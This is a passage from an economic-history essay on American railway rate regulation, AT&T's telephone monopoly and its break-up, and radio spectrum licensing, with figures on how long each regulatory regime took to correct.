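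Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) takes almost the opposite view. Martin argued that between 1906 and 1917 the ICC sided with shippers and refused rate increases while wages and prices rose, so investors stopped providing capital and the railways could not cope with wartime traffic. Scribner's *Slow Train Coming* (2013), published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, likewise dates the railways' long decline from the start of heavy regulation. Martin's case is good for the decade before the war, since the ICC did turn down general increases in 1911 and investment did weaken, although a nearly complete network also needed less new capital. It explains much less of the later decline, in which the railways' share of intercity freight fell from about three-quarters in 1929 to 38 per cent in 1980. GAO attributes the railways' decline to regulation along with subsidised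 highways and waterways, the movement of industry, and poor labour productivity.

After repeal, inflation-adjusted rates fell by about 22 per cent in the 1980s, while the railways' average return on investment rose from about 2.5 to 4.9 per cent. Returns could rise as rates fell because costs fell too. Martin thought the ICC held rates too low before 1917, but the fall after repeal is rough evidence that this was not its main effect in the later period, since removing such a limit should have raised rates. By then the worst effect of regulation was probably that railways could not easily close lines, sign contracts or change rates quickly.

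None of the three accounts fits all 93 years, and capture by the railways fits only parts of them. Established truckers came closer to controlling their regulator after 1935 than the railways ever had. The economist Sam Peltzman proposed in 1976 that a regulator usually divides the gains among several groups to keep the support of each. The grain decision fits this well, since the Commission would have let Southern keep most of its rate cut and given the river ports a 16 per cent cushion.

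### What repeal took

A committee of President Eisenhower's cabinet recommended in 1955 that railways and truckers have much more freedom to set prices, and in 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress to end minimum rates for bulk goods. Neither proposal made much progress in Congress. Counting from 1955, correction took 25 years.

The railways' financial trouble eventually forced Congress to act. Penn Central, the largest railway in the north-east, went bankrupt in 1970, and several of its neighbours also failed. A 1973 act merged them into Conrail, a company under federal control, which received roughly $7 billion of public money before the government sold it in 1987 for under $2 billion. By the mid-1970s about a third of the largest railways were losing money, and the industry had put off over $4 billion of maintenance and investment. The harm done before the problem was corrected therefore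 included decayed track and lost service as well as the expense of the rescue.

Congress loosened rate control in a 1976 act, which also required the ICC to work out what revenue an efficient railway needed and to help the industry earn it, according to a Federal Railroad Administration report. The Commission at first read the new freedoms narrowly, but by April 1980 the Interstate Commerce Commission (1980) was reporting that it had eased its restrictions on contracts and freed rates for fresh fruit and vegetables. New commissioners had changed its direction before Congress changed its powers again, which is evidence against the view that capture is permanent.

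Two acts in 1980 completed most of the deregulation. The Motor Carrier Act opened trucking to newcomers in July, over the objections of the truckers and the Teamsters, and certificates that had cost their owners large sums became worthless. The Staggers Rail Act, passed in October, let railways set most rates, sign private contracts with shippers and abandon lines more easily. By then most railways had switched to supporting deregulation. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Freight Rail Regulation* (2015), one clear aim of the reforms was to raise railway revenue, so the repeal had industry support, as most extensions of regulation had.

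In the 1980s the railways' share of freight stopped falling, service became more reliable, and accidents caused by defective track declined as companies spent more on it. According to an article by economists in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, freight carried per mile of route more than tripled between 1980 and 2008. This was not all due to the Staggers Act. Demand for low-sulphur western coal grew greatly after Congress tightened air pollution limits in 1990, and coal filled many of the trains.

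Railways roughly halved their workforce during the 1980s, towns lost branch lines, and shippers whose freight crossed two railways sometimes lost the single joint rate that had covered the trip. Captive shippers, such as a power station or grain elevator with only one railway and no practical alternative, were the hardest to help. They can challenge a rate only if it exceeds 180 per cent of the variable cost of the service. In the main test, the shipper has to design an imaginary railway and show that it could do the job for less. All five shippers' associations that GAO contacted called the relief procedures burdensome, slow and expensive. Railway Age's *Shippers' Lot Is Not a Happy One* recounts how the ICC rejected a simpler test in 1988 and an appeals court struck down another in 1993. In 1995 Congress ordered the regulator to produce a cheaper method for small cases.

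The correction was thus fairly complete on rates. Ten years after the Staggers Act, most rates were free of regulation. Congress abolished the ICC in 1995 but transferred the remaining rate protections and the 1920 power over mergers to a successor, the Surface Transportation Board.

### From 39 railways to six

In 1980 the United States had 39 Class I railways, the category for the largest carriers, and the top four earned 35 per cent of the revenue. By 1987 there were 17, and by 2000 there were seven, with the top four earning about 90 per cent. Part of the fall came from reclassifying smaller companies, but most of it was real. Two railways dominate the west and two others the east. Canadian Pacific bought Kansas City Southern in 2023, which left six Class I railways.

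Consolidation helped produce the savings, because a railway's cost per ton falls as its lines get busier, but it also left shippers with fewer alternatives. Average real rates stopped falling around 2004 and then rose for about a decade. Economists hired by the Board to study the rise attributed it more to higher costs and slower productivity growth than to market power, although that finding does not help a shipper served by only one railway.

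The Board is now considering an $85 billion merger of Union Pacific, in the west, and Norfolk Southern, in the east, that would create the first coast-to-coast freight railway. The Board alone decides whether to approve it, and the Justice Department can only comment (Trains, *Seven state attorneys general ask Justice Department to scrutinize UP-NS merger*, 2026). This arrangement descends from the act of 1920. The merger is also the first to face the stricter rules the Board adopted in 2001, which require the largest railways to show that a merger would enhance competition.

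In January the Surface Transportation Board (2026) rejected the first application as incomplete. It accepted a revised one in May, halted the review until the companies supplied more information, and restarted it on 18 August (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). In September the Board unanimously refused to dismiss the application. Union Pacific (2026) expects to complete the deal in the second half of 2027.

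Over 130 filings arrived around the 18 November deadline for comments. *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments* (Mathews, 2026), by the head of a passengers' association that opposes the merger, reports objections from three of the four other large railways and from major farm and chemical shippers. Some trucking companies support the merger. The merging railways say most of their unions do too, while the unions against it say they represent over 70 per cent of the unionised workforce. The merging railways have until 16 February 2027 to respond. Final briefs are due on 28 May, and the Board must decide within 90 days of closing the record, according to *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision* (Rocker, 2026), a notice to Union Pacific's customers.

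### Couplers and brakes

Congress regulated railway safety in the same period, and most of those rules are still in force. In the 1880s workers joined freight cars by standing between them, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping in a pin. Many lost fingers or hands, and hundreds died each year. Safer equipment was already available. George Westinghouse had invented the air brake a few years before Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, and the car builders' association chose a Janney-type coupler as its standard in 1887. But a railway that bought new couplers gained little while other railways' cars in the same trains still had the old ones, and mixing the two types could be more dangerous than using either alone.

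The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required every railway in interstate commerce to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train. The ICC extended the 1898 deadline to 1900 after railways pleaded that they could not afford to comply. Within a decade of the act, deaths from coupling had more than halved, even though the workforce had grown.

Like the gauge conversion, the switch to automatic couplers was worthwhile only if all the railways made it together. Congress coordinated it by statute after engineers had settled on a design. The statute specified the result, that cars couple on impact without anyone going between them. Once the railways had refitted their cars, they had no reason to want the old couplers back, so their investment protected the rule. Rate regulation worked differently because every new rate took money from one group and gave it to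 another, and the losers had reason to seek a change the next year.

Safety enforcement moved from the ICC to the new Federal Railroad Administration in 1967, and Congress left it in place when it deregulated rates in 1980. The coupler requirement is still federal law. Rate control also affected safety, because railways that earned too little under it spent less on their track.

Safety rules can create protected interests too, particularly when legislators specify jobs instead of results. Arkansas passed laws in 1907 and 1913 that set minimum train crews, including a fireman to tend the boiler. Unions defended them as safety measures, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1968, long after the railways had replaced steam engines with diesels.

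## Legal monopoly and the telephone

From 1907 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the main telephone company in the United States, asked to be regulated, arguing that one firm should run the whole network under public supervision. Most American railways, by contrast, put up with rate regulation or fought it. AT&T got most of what it wanted, partly because its size helped to persuade officials that the telephone was a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than two. Their rules then kept rivals out, so AT&T stayed large. This arrangement lasted until the 1980s. Most governments in Western Europe ran the telephone themselves under a legal monopoly, and many kept the monopoly until 1998.

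### Competition after the Bell patents

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. AT&T and its affiliated companies, known as the Bell System or Bell, had a monopoly on the American telephone business until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. They mostly served the business districts of large cities. According to Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, their return on investment averaged almost 46 per cent a year in this period, and there were only about 266,000 telephones at the end of it.

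Independent companies then appeared by the thousand, many of them in small towns and farming districts that Bell had ignored. In 1907, at their peak, they had 3.0 million telephones to Bell's 3.1 million, or 49 per cent of the total. Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment fell to about 8 per cent. Bell's business rates fell about as much in towns where it had no rival as in towns where it had one, and AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, took this as proof that the company's own savings had lowered rates. Gabel replies that Bell had achieved nothing comparable while its patents protected it.

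Rival networks usually did not connect with each other. In 1902, 451 of the 1,002 larger towns and cities with telephones had more than one company, and anyone there who wanted to reach every subscriber had to rent two telephones. Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) argues that this arrangement, known as dual service, made the network spread faster, because each company tried to win customers by reaching places its rival did not. By 1920, 39 per cent of American farms had a telephone, compared with 30 per cent of all households. In Iowa, where independents were strong, 86 per cent of farms had one, while in South Carolina 6 per cent did. Competition was only part of the reason for such differences. On its own, the value of farms explains 29 per cent of the variation between states in Mueller's figures, while the independents' market share on its own explains 13 per cent.

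### How AT&T recovered its position

Bell controlled the long-distance lines and refused to connect them to competing exchanges. This confined each independent company to its own area and made bankers reluctant to lend to it. When the independents tried to build a national long-distance network in 1899, their main backer withdrew at the request of the banker J. P. Morgan, according to Gabel. Bell also refused to sell the independents equipment, but this backfired because independent manufacturers emerged to supply them and led in automatic switching.

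Bell went further in the South. Weiman and Levin (1994), in *Preying for Monopoly?*, find that Southern Bell set prices below cost where rivals appeared, leaving them without the money to expand. It also built long-distance lines ahead of demand to isolate companies in small towns, and lobbied city governments to weaken its rivals.

In 1907 a group of bankers including Morgan took control of AT&T and brought back Vail, who had run it in the 1880s. Vail slowed construction and bought independent companies instead. By 1912 Bell had 5.1 million telephones and the independents 3.6 million. Vail's slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". By universal service he meant a single network on which all subscribers could call each other, rather than a telephone in every home. The historian MacDougall argues that long-distance service mattered to AT&T in these years mainly as a political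 argument for putting everything under one management.

Vail also dropped AT&T's old opposition to regulation. He wrote in the company's annual report for 1910 that if states were going to control the telephone, "there should also be state protection" from competitors who served only the profitable areas.

### The Kingsbury Commitment and the acts of 1921 and 1934

Vail's purchases led to threats of antitrust prosecution and nationalisation. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the Attorney General promising that AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing exchanges and open its long-distance lines to independent telephone companies.

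The independents celebrated the Kingsbury Commitment, but Mueller shows that it gave them little. To use Bell's long-distance lines, an independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. The offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, although 95 per cent of calls were shorter than that, and Bell's subscribers could not call the independent's subscribers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the offer.

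The promise to stop buying rivals slowed consolidation for a few years. Then the Justice Department began to let Bell and independents swap territories, as long as Bell's share of the country's telephones did not grow. Each swap left both companies with local monopolies. The promise had also never covered companies that did not compete with Bell. By Gabel's figures, Bell bought over 241,000 telephones and sold 58,000 between 1913 and 1917.

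Many customers wanted dual service to end. In Los Angeles, voters in 1915 supported compulsory connection between the two systems by 63,194 to 14,921. But an engineer's report to the city had estimated that switching calls between them would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year, about a third of the two companies' combined revenue, and had recommended a merger. The city refused to renew Bell's franchise, and a merged company owned by Bell began work in May 1917. That November, 63 per cent of Kentucky's voters voted to exempt telephone companies from the state constitution's ban on mergers between competitors. Internal letters quoted by Mueller show that Bell was withholding unified service in Kentucky until it could also get higher rates. Simply connecting the networks would have given customers what they wanted and left Bell with nothing to bargain with.

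In August 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took over the telephone system and ran it for a year. Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, calls this "the nail in the coffin of competition". The Postmaster General approved about $50 million in rate increases, $42 million of it for AT&T, and the new long-distance rates stayed in force for years.

The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 ended what remained of the Kingsbury Commitment. It exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from the antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) approved them. Independent owners lobbied for the act alongside Bell because many wanted to sell. By 1934 the ICC had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. AT&T figures reproduced there show that Bell bought about 1.1 million telephones from 1921 to 1934 and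 sold about 150,000. The ICC had been responsible for interstate telephone rates since 1910, under the same act that let it suspend railway rates. From then until 1934 it dealt with telephone rates in four cases, none important.

The Communications Act of 1934 moved these powers to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Mueller finds no discussion of affordable telephones for all in the records of the act's passage, although many later writers credited the act with that policy. Congress worried that AT&T had become too powerful for the states to regulate. The act nevertheless kept the merger exemption and required companies to get the FCC's permission before building new interstate lines.

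The FCC did lower prices, winning a series of cuts in long-distance rates between 1935 and 1945. State regulators, who had to approve increases in local rates at the same time, found this embarrassing. In the early 1950s they and a senator, Ernest McFarland, overcame the FCC's objections and had long-distance charges cover more of the cost of local networks. The shift was small at first, from 3 to 5 per cent of local plant, but it grew. It gave households with cheap local service a stake in the monopoly, much as rate regulation had given river ports and truckers a stake in the ICC. When competitors appeared in the 1970s, AT&T and its regulators argued that competition would destroy universal service, which by then meant a telephone that every household could afford.

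### Did regulation create the monopoly?

Thierer argues that telephone competition ended because governments stopped it. He thinks AT&T's tactics explain little, since every firm would like to exclude its competitors. Some of the best evidence for his view comes from the state commissions. In 1912 Ohio's commission refused to let a company serve the village of New Washington, even though the company offered lower rates than the existing one and had the village government's support. Mueller, who disagrees with Thierer about the cities, found that competition in small towns and rural areas stayed vigorous until commissions suppressed it.

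In larger towns the decline started too early for this explanation. Mueller's count of towns of over 5,000 people with dual service peaked at 483 in 1904 and had fallen to 310 by the start of 1913, when many states were only beginning to regulate telephones. Bell's purchases account for much of the fall, but customers also switched voluntarily. In Buffalo, New York, where neither company had bought the other, the head of the independent company reported in 1916 that subscribers were drifting to the larger exchange. He strongly supported competition, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

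Mueller attributes the consolidation of telephone service to a network effect. Subscribers wanted to reach everybody, and a single network in each town let them do so. A single network did not make the service cheaper to provide, at least at first, and the companies wanted mergers partly so that they could raise rates. The officials who called the telephone a natural monopoly were therefore probably right that most towns would end up with one network, but wrong to attribute this to lower costs.

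This explains why a town would end up with one network, but not why the same company should own the networks in most towns, the long-distance lines and the factory that made the equipment. AT&T acquired these by buying other companies, and antitrust law could have prevented it, as Mueller accepts. The Willis-Graham Act, a permissive rule, instead protected the purchases. The strongest version of Thierer's claim is wrong, because Bell had recovered most of its lead before regulators did much. But regulation allowed Bell to complete its monopoly legally, and then made that monopoly very hard to challenge.

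Gabel suggests that compulsory connection before 1907 would have left a more evenly balanced industry. Compulsory connection had few supporters at the time. Many independents opposed it because their main attraction was that they reached places no one else did. States later tried to impose it, and California's supreme court called it confiscatory in 1913, while Wisconsin's upheld it in 1916.

### State monopolies in Europe

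Britain's telephone monopoly came from an 1869 act, passed before the telephone was invented, that gave the Post Office the sole right to run telegraphs. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was a kind of telegraph. The Post Office, which had telegraph revenue to protect, licensed private companies in return for a tenth of their receipts. It took over the long-distance lines in 1896 and bought out the largest company, the National Telephone Company, at the start of 1912 for about £12.5 million. Only a few places kept separate systems, and Hull's municipal network outlasted the rest. France nationalised its main telephone company in 1889, and the German post office ran the service from the beginning.

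The early results were poor. AT&T's statistics, which Mueller reproduces, show that the United States had 0.36 telephones per hundred people in 1895 and Europe had 0.25. By 1912 the figures were 8.8 and 0.7. AT&T had an interest in making public ownership look bad, and Americans' greater wealth may explain part of the gap. But Sweden, the one European country where private companies had competed seriously, went on to have the most telephones per person in Europe, even though its government bought out the last large private company in 1918.

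### Suits and rulings, 1949 to 1968

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, which supplied over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. The department wanted to split Western Electric into three competing firms and require AT&T to buy equipment through open bidding. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied against this and had the case frozen during the Korean War. In 1954 AT&T gave the Justice Department a list of concessions it would accept, and the consent decree of January 1956 largely followed that list. AT&T kept Western Electric, licensed its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone, and agreed to stay out of other industries. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee called the result "devoid of merit".

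Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect of making the patents free. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the suit with 70,180 patents of other owners that had the same publication year, technical class and number of early citations. Then they counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Bell's patents were then cited more often until about 1960, when the average Bell patent expired. Over the first five years, citations of Bell's patents were 17 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 32 per cent in citations by start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6 per cent in citations by large, old companies.

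About 42 per cent of the patents applied mainly to telephone equipment, and the study found no increase in citations to them. Rivals could now copy Bell's designs for free, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion. Citations are a rough measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but that should affect both groups alike and would not explain a gap that opened just after AT&T offered to license its patents.

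Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, cites the decree as a case of officials focusing on the existing telephone market and missing the computing market that was about to appear. This fairly describes what they intended, but the decree seems to have helped the new industry by accident. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the suit with letting independent semiconductor firms get started, because it opened up Bell's transistor technology.

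Small manufacturers meanwhile challenged AT&T's rule that customers could attach only AT&T-supplied devices to their telephones. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in November 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The case took eight years, and AT&T interpreted the ruling narrowly.

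The Carterfone, on sale from 1959, was a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sued AT&T in 1965, and in 1968 the FCC struck down the ban on attachments. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it to connect any other firm's equipment to the network. The FCC replaced that requirement with a registration scheme in 1975, and court challenges to the scheme ended in 1977. Customers could then plug in a rival's telephone directly, 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

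### The break-up of 1984

By the early 1970s new companies were selling long-distance service over microwave radio, which needed no wires between cities. They still had to reach customers through Bell's local networks, and AT&T was as reluctant to connect them as it had been to connect the independents in the 1890s. Just before the break-up, Bell had over 85 per cent of both local and long-distance service. Time magazine counted 1,618 surviving independents, which had the remaining telephones.

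The Justice Department sued again in November 1974. The trial began in 1981, and the Defense Department again pressed for a settlement. This time the official in charge, William Baxter, refused to settle without a break-up and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982, just over seven years after the suit began. On 1 January 1984 its local companies became seven independent regional firms, the "Baby Bells". The decree required the Baby Bells to give every long-distance company equal access to their customers, and barred them from manufacturing equipment and, in general, from long-distance service. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and was freed from the 1956 ban on entering other industries.

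*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the share of its equipment that Bell bought from Western Electric fell quickly, from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The paper also compares patents by American inventors in 232 technical categories where Bell had been active before the suit with patents in closely related categories where it had not. The two sets followed the same trend until 1982. From then until 1990, patenting in Bell's categories was 19 per cent higher than the comparison would predict (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent). This was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to American inventors.

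Many people had feared for Bell Labs. To estimate what Bell would have done if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a weighted average of other companies (49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric) that had matched its patenting up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this stand-in, a fall of 24 per cent. A similar comparison found that they filed about 16 more a year of the kind that other inventors cite most. A monopolist has less reason to replace products it already sells, and Bell had sometimes buried inventions. One of its engineers developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret for fear that people would make fewer calls if callers could be recorded. (Cellular telephones, which Bell Labs proposed in 1947, waited mainly for radio frequencies.)

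The study of the break-up is harder to interpret than the study of the 1956 decree. The FCC had already admitted some competitors in the 1970s, and computers were changing communications technology in the same years, perhaps most in the categories where Bell worked. The government also dropped its antitrust case against IBM, which made up nearly half of the comparison for Bell, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested for changes in patent law and regulation and still found the effect. They also found that oil-related patents rose about 15 per cent after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The direction of the effect is probably right, though its size is uncertain. The contrast with 1956 also fits the history, since telephone innovation picked up only when equipment makers had customers.

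After the break-up, AT&T faced real competition in long distance. By the FCC's count, its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent in 1994. But each Baby Bell still had a near-monopoly on local service in its own region.

### The 1996 Act and the mergers

Congress tried to open local telephone service to competition with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act overrode state laws that kept competitors out and required the established companies to connect with new ones and lease them parts of their networks. In return, the Baby Bells could sell long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their local markets. The FCC took over 100 actions to carry out the act, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), which draws lessons from it for AI. The local companies fought the leasing rules in court for years,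 and after losing a case in 2004 the FCC dropped the most important of them. New companies that had depended on leased lines and switches shrank or closed.

The Baby Bells bought each other. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought its former parent, AT&T, and took the name, and in 2006 it added BellSouth. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, became Verizon in 2000 and later bought MCI, the long-distance company whose complaints had helped bring about the 1974 suit. Qwest bought the seventh, US West, in 2000, and CenturyLink bought Qwest in 2011. Brookings concludes that over the thirty years "scale won". Seven regional companies had become three, and local and long-distance service again had the same owners.

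But the old monopoly did not return. AT&T had spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, now part of Nokia, and no telephone company has since owned an equipment maker with anything like Western Electric's position. Cable and mobile companies compete for customers with their own networks, so they depend less on the Baby Bells' lines. Mueller's history suggests this would happen, since the independents of the 1890s also competed by building networks.

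### European and American dates compared

British customers had complained about waiting lists for telephones since the 1940s. In 1977 an official committee recommended taking telephones away from the Post Office, and a 1981 act did this and let the government license competitors. The government sold just over half of the new company, British Telecom, in November 1984, ten months after the American break-up.

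In a 1987 policy paper, the European Commission proposed opening telecommunications to competition. It began with equipment in 1988. Later directives required member states to open the whole market by 1 January 1998, though a few got extra time, including Greece, which had until the end of 2000.

| Place | Start of legal monopoly | First official move against it | Main correction | Time to correction |
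|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1921 | 1949 suit | 1984 break-up | 35 years |
| Britain | 1912 | 1977 committee report | 1984 privatisation | 7 years |
| European Union | Varied (France 1889) | 1987 policy paper | 1998 opening | 11 years |

Counting from the first official move makes the Europeans look faster. If the British count started with the complaints of the 1940s, it would be close to the American one, and the British monopoly lasted longer overall. Even so, European governments moved quickly once they decided to act. They owned the telephone companies and could change the law themselves, whereas the American government had to defeat a private company in court while its own Defense Department took the company's side. The Europeans also had the American example to follow.

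They changed less of the structure, though. Britain sold British Telecom in one piece and until 1991 licensed only one rival, Mercury, to run a national fixed network. British Telecom kept the local lines that competitors needed to reach their customers. In 2006 the regulator had the company move those lines into a separate division, Openreach. The company did not agree to make Openreach a legally separate subsidiary until 2017, 33 years after the sale, and it still owns Openreach.

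## Assigned rights and the radio spectrum

Bell Labs' plan for cellular telephones had to wait for radio frequencies, and American customers could not subscribe until 1983. Federal officials decided who could use each frequency and for what purpose, a method that came from a 1927 law. Congress passed that law when radio was used mainly for ships' messages and a few hundred broadcasting stations, and officials later applied the method to television, mobile telephones and satellites. The method's history is probably the strongest historical case against early rules, because one regulatory delay may have cost tens of billions of dollars and Congress kept the method for decades after its own agencies had asked to change it.

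### Interference and the Radio Act of 1927

Two stations that transmit on the same or neighbouring frequencies in the same area interfere, and listeners may hear neither clearly. The Radio Act of 1912 dealt with point-to-point messages, mainly to and from ships. When broadcasting began around 1920, the Department of Commerce under Herbert Hoover applied the act to broadcasting too. The department generally respected the claim of whoever had used a frequency first, and when somebody sold a station, it usually transferred the licence to the buyer.

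Federal courts then took away the department's powers. In 1923 an appeals court held that Hoover had no real discretion to refuse a licence. In a 1926 case against the Zenith Radio Corporation, another court held that he could not assign wavelengths or hours either. Hoover did not appeal, and in July 1926 he announced that he would stop enforcing the rules. For seven months stations could move to any frequency they liked.

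In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant a licence when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC replaced it in 1934. Licences were free, and each specified the holder, frequency, equipment and service. If several applicants wanted the same licence, officials held a comparative hearing to decide who would serve the public best. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, points out that a television station could not stop broadcasting and use its frequency for mobile telephones.

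Broadcasting licences lasted at most three years, so each had something like a sunset clause. This did little to prevent lock-in, because the commission normally renewed them.

### Why licence holders defended the system

The economist Harvey Levin estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of stations in the main television band came from the licence itself. Officials issued few licences, which kept each one valuable. Anyone who had bought a station had also paid the market price for its licence, so a later charge would have made them pay twice. Operating certificates had given truckers the same kind of stake. Broadcasters said they had earned free use of the airwaves by serving the public, and in 1989 their trade association was still calling this a long-standing understanding with the government.

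Hazlett argues that members of Congress also gained. The First Amendment barred them from telling stations what to broadcast, but a station that needed its licence renewed would follow informal suggestions. He describes the 1927 act as a deal in which established broadcasters accepted vague public duties in return for protection from newcomers. By the 1970s, researchers had found that the hearings did not produce the public-service programmes that were meant to justify them.

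The FCC itself tried to change the system. It began charging licence fees in 1970, but the courts ruled that it had no authority to charge them, and it had to refund the money. Congress then refused to grant that authority. Because the regulator wanted reform and the legislature blocked it, this is not regulatory capture in the usual sense.

The law also blocked the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, in which someone profits by paying for the better outcome. A mobile telephone company could buy a television station, but the licence would still allow only television.

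### Coase's argument and the first auctions

Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed in 1951 that the government auction licences. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, replied that "it is merely the fashion of economists to amuse themselves" with such ideas. The economist Ronald Coase found this reply so feeble that he concluded Herzel must be right.

Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, made the full case for selling rights to frequencies. The Supreme Court had justified regulation in 1943 because the spectrum could not accommodate everybody who wanted to use it. Coase answered that almost every resource is scarce. If one person grew wheat on a piece of land while another used it as a car park, there would be chaos, and the law prevents this by giving somebody the exclusive right to the land. Coase argued that a government could define and sell rights to frequencies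 in the same way. Owners could then trade them, and each frequency would pass to whoever valued it most. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he asked why a commission should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi firm, an oil company or a film studio.

Coase's proposal separates two jobs that the 1927 act combined. An authority has to define the rights and stop trespassers, but it does not also have to choose the users and uses.

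Hazlett lists over two dozen failed attempts between 1927 and 1992 to charge for licences. A bill for licence fees passed the House of Representatives in 1932. The Commerce Department recommended auctions in 1972, President Carter did so in 1979, and from 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every year.

In 1981 Congress allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery instead of by hearing. The FCC had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award and could not hold a hearing for each. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many from firms that existed only on paper, with engineering plans written by companies known as application mills. Hazlett cites an estimate that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the process. Winners could sell their licences, so resale often determined the eventual operator anyway, but the money went to the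 lottery winner rather than the Treasury.

Congress finally authorised auctions in the 1993 budget law, partly to raise revenue. The first began on 25 July 1994 and ran for 47 rounds over five days, selling ten nationwide licences for advanced paging and messaging for $617 million. Total winning bids passed $20 billion by April 1996, although some bidders later defaulted.

Hazlett counts 67 years from the 1927 act to the first auction. The auction came 22 years after the first official recommendation, in 1972, and 35 years after Coase's article, the same time to correction as for AT&T's monopoly. The correction was partial, because the 1993 law exempted over-the-air radio and television and the renewal of existing licences, which protected the holders who had most to lose.

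### The wait for mobile telephones

In 1952 the FCC reserved a wide band of frequencies for television, but stations made little use of its upper end. The agency opened an inquiry into finding more room for mobile telephones in 1968. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, judges that the technology was ready by the early 1970s. The FCC could not decide who should offer the service. AT&T argued that one company per city would use the frequencies most efficiently. Its would-be rivals wanted AT&T kept out because mobile telephones might one day compete with its local telephone monopoly. In 1974 and 1975 the FCC favoured a single operator, but in 1981 it settled on two per city, one of them the local telephone company. Service began in Chicago in late 1983.

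In a 1991 study for a consulting firm, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that the delay had cost the United States about $85 billion. (Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, give the figure as more than $86 billion.) The 1991 study assumes a ten-year delay, which works out to an average loss of roughly $8.5 billion a year. It therefore attributes all ten years to the FCC and does not show how much of the delay a different policy would have avoided.

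Hausman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. He collected prices and subscriber numbers for the thirty largest American cities and their suburbs from 1989 to 1993. After controlling for income, population and commuting time, he found that a 10 per cent higher price meant about 5 per cent fewer subscribers, an elasticity of 0.51.

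The difficulty is that nobody had observed demand at very high prices. Hausman therefore drew the demand curve in two ways. If it is a straight line, the surplus equals total spending divided by twice the elasticity:

surplus = $24 billion ÷ (2 × 0.51) ≈ $23.5 billion a year

This estimate uses rounded spending for 1996. Hausman's own figure is $24.2 billion. If the elasticity is instead the same at every price, the surplus is infinite, because some customers would pay any price. Hausman cut off the calculation at the 1985 price and got $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

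He then estimated what consumers lost in 1983 by not having a service that was already ten years old. Assuming prices 50 per cent above those of 1994, he put the loss for that year at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. Assuming also that demand was half as large, because early telephones did less, he put it at $16.7 billion. His estimate for the whole delay was close to $100 billion. Both 1983 figures assume a constant-elasticity demand curve. A straight-line demand curve would bring the lower one below $10 billion, near the yearly average in the 1991 study.

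Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared, disliked the statistical method but found the lower estimates believable, since the keenest business customer would surely have paid $100 a month. He noted that Hausman had left out companies' lost profits and any inventions that people abandoned because they expected similar delays, both of which would raise the total. Hausman also left out any effect on the prices of ordinary telephone calls, which Pakes thought was probably small because regulators controlled those prices.

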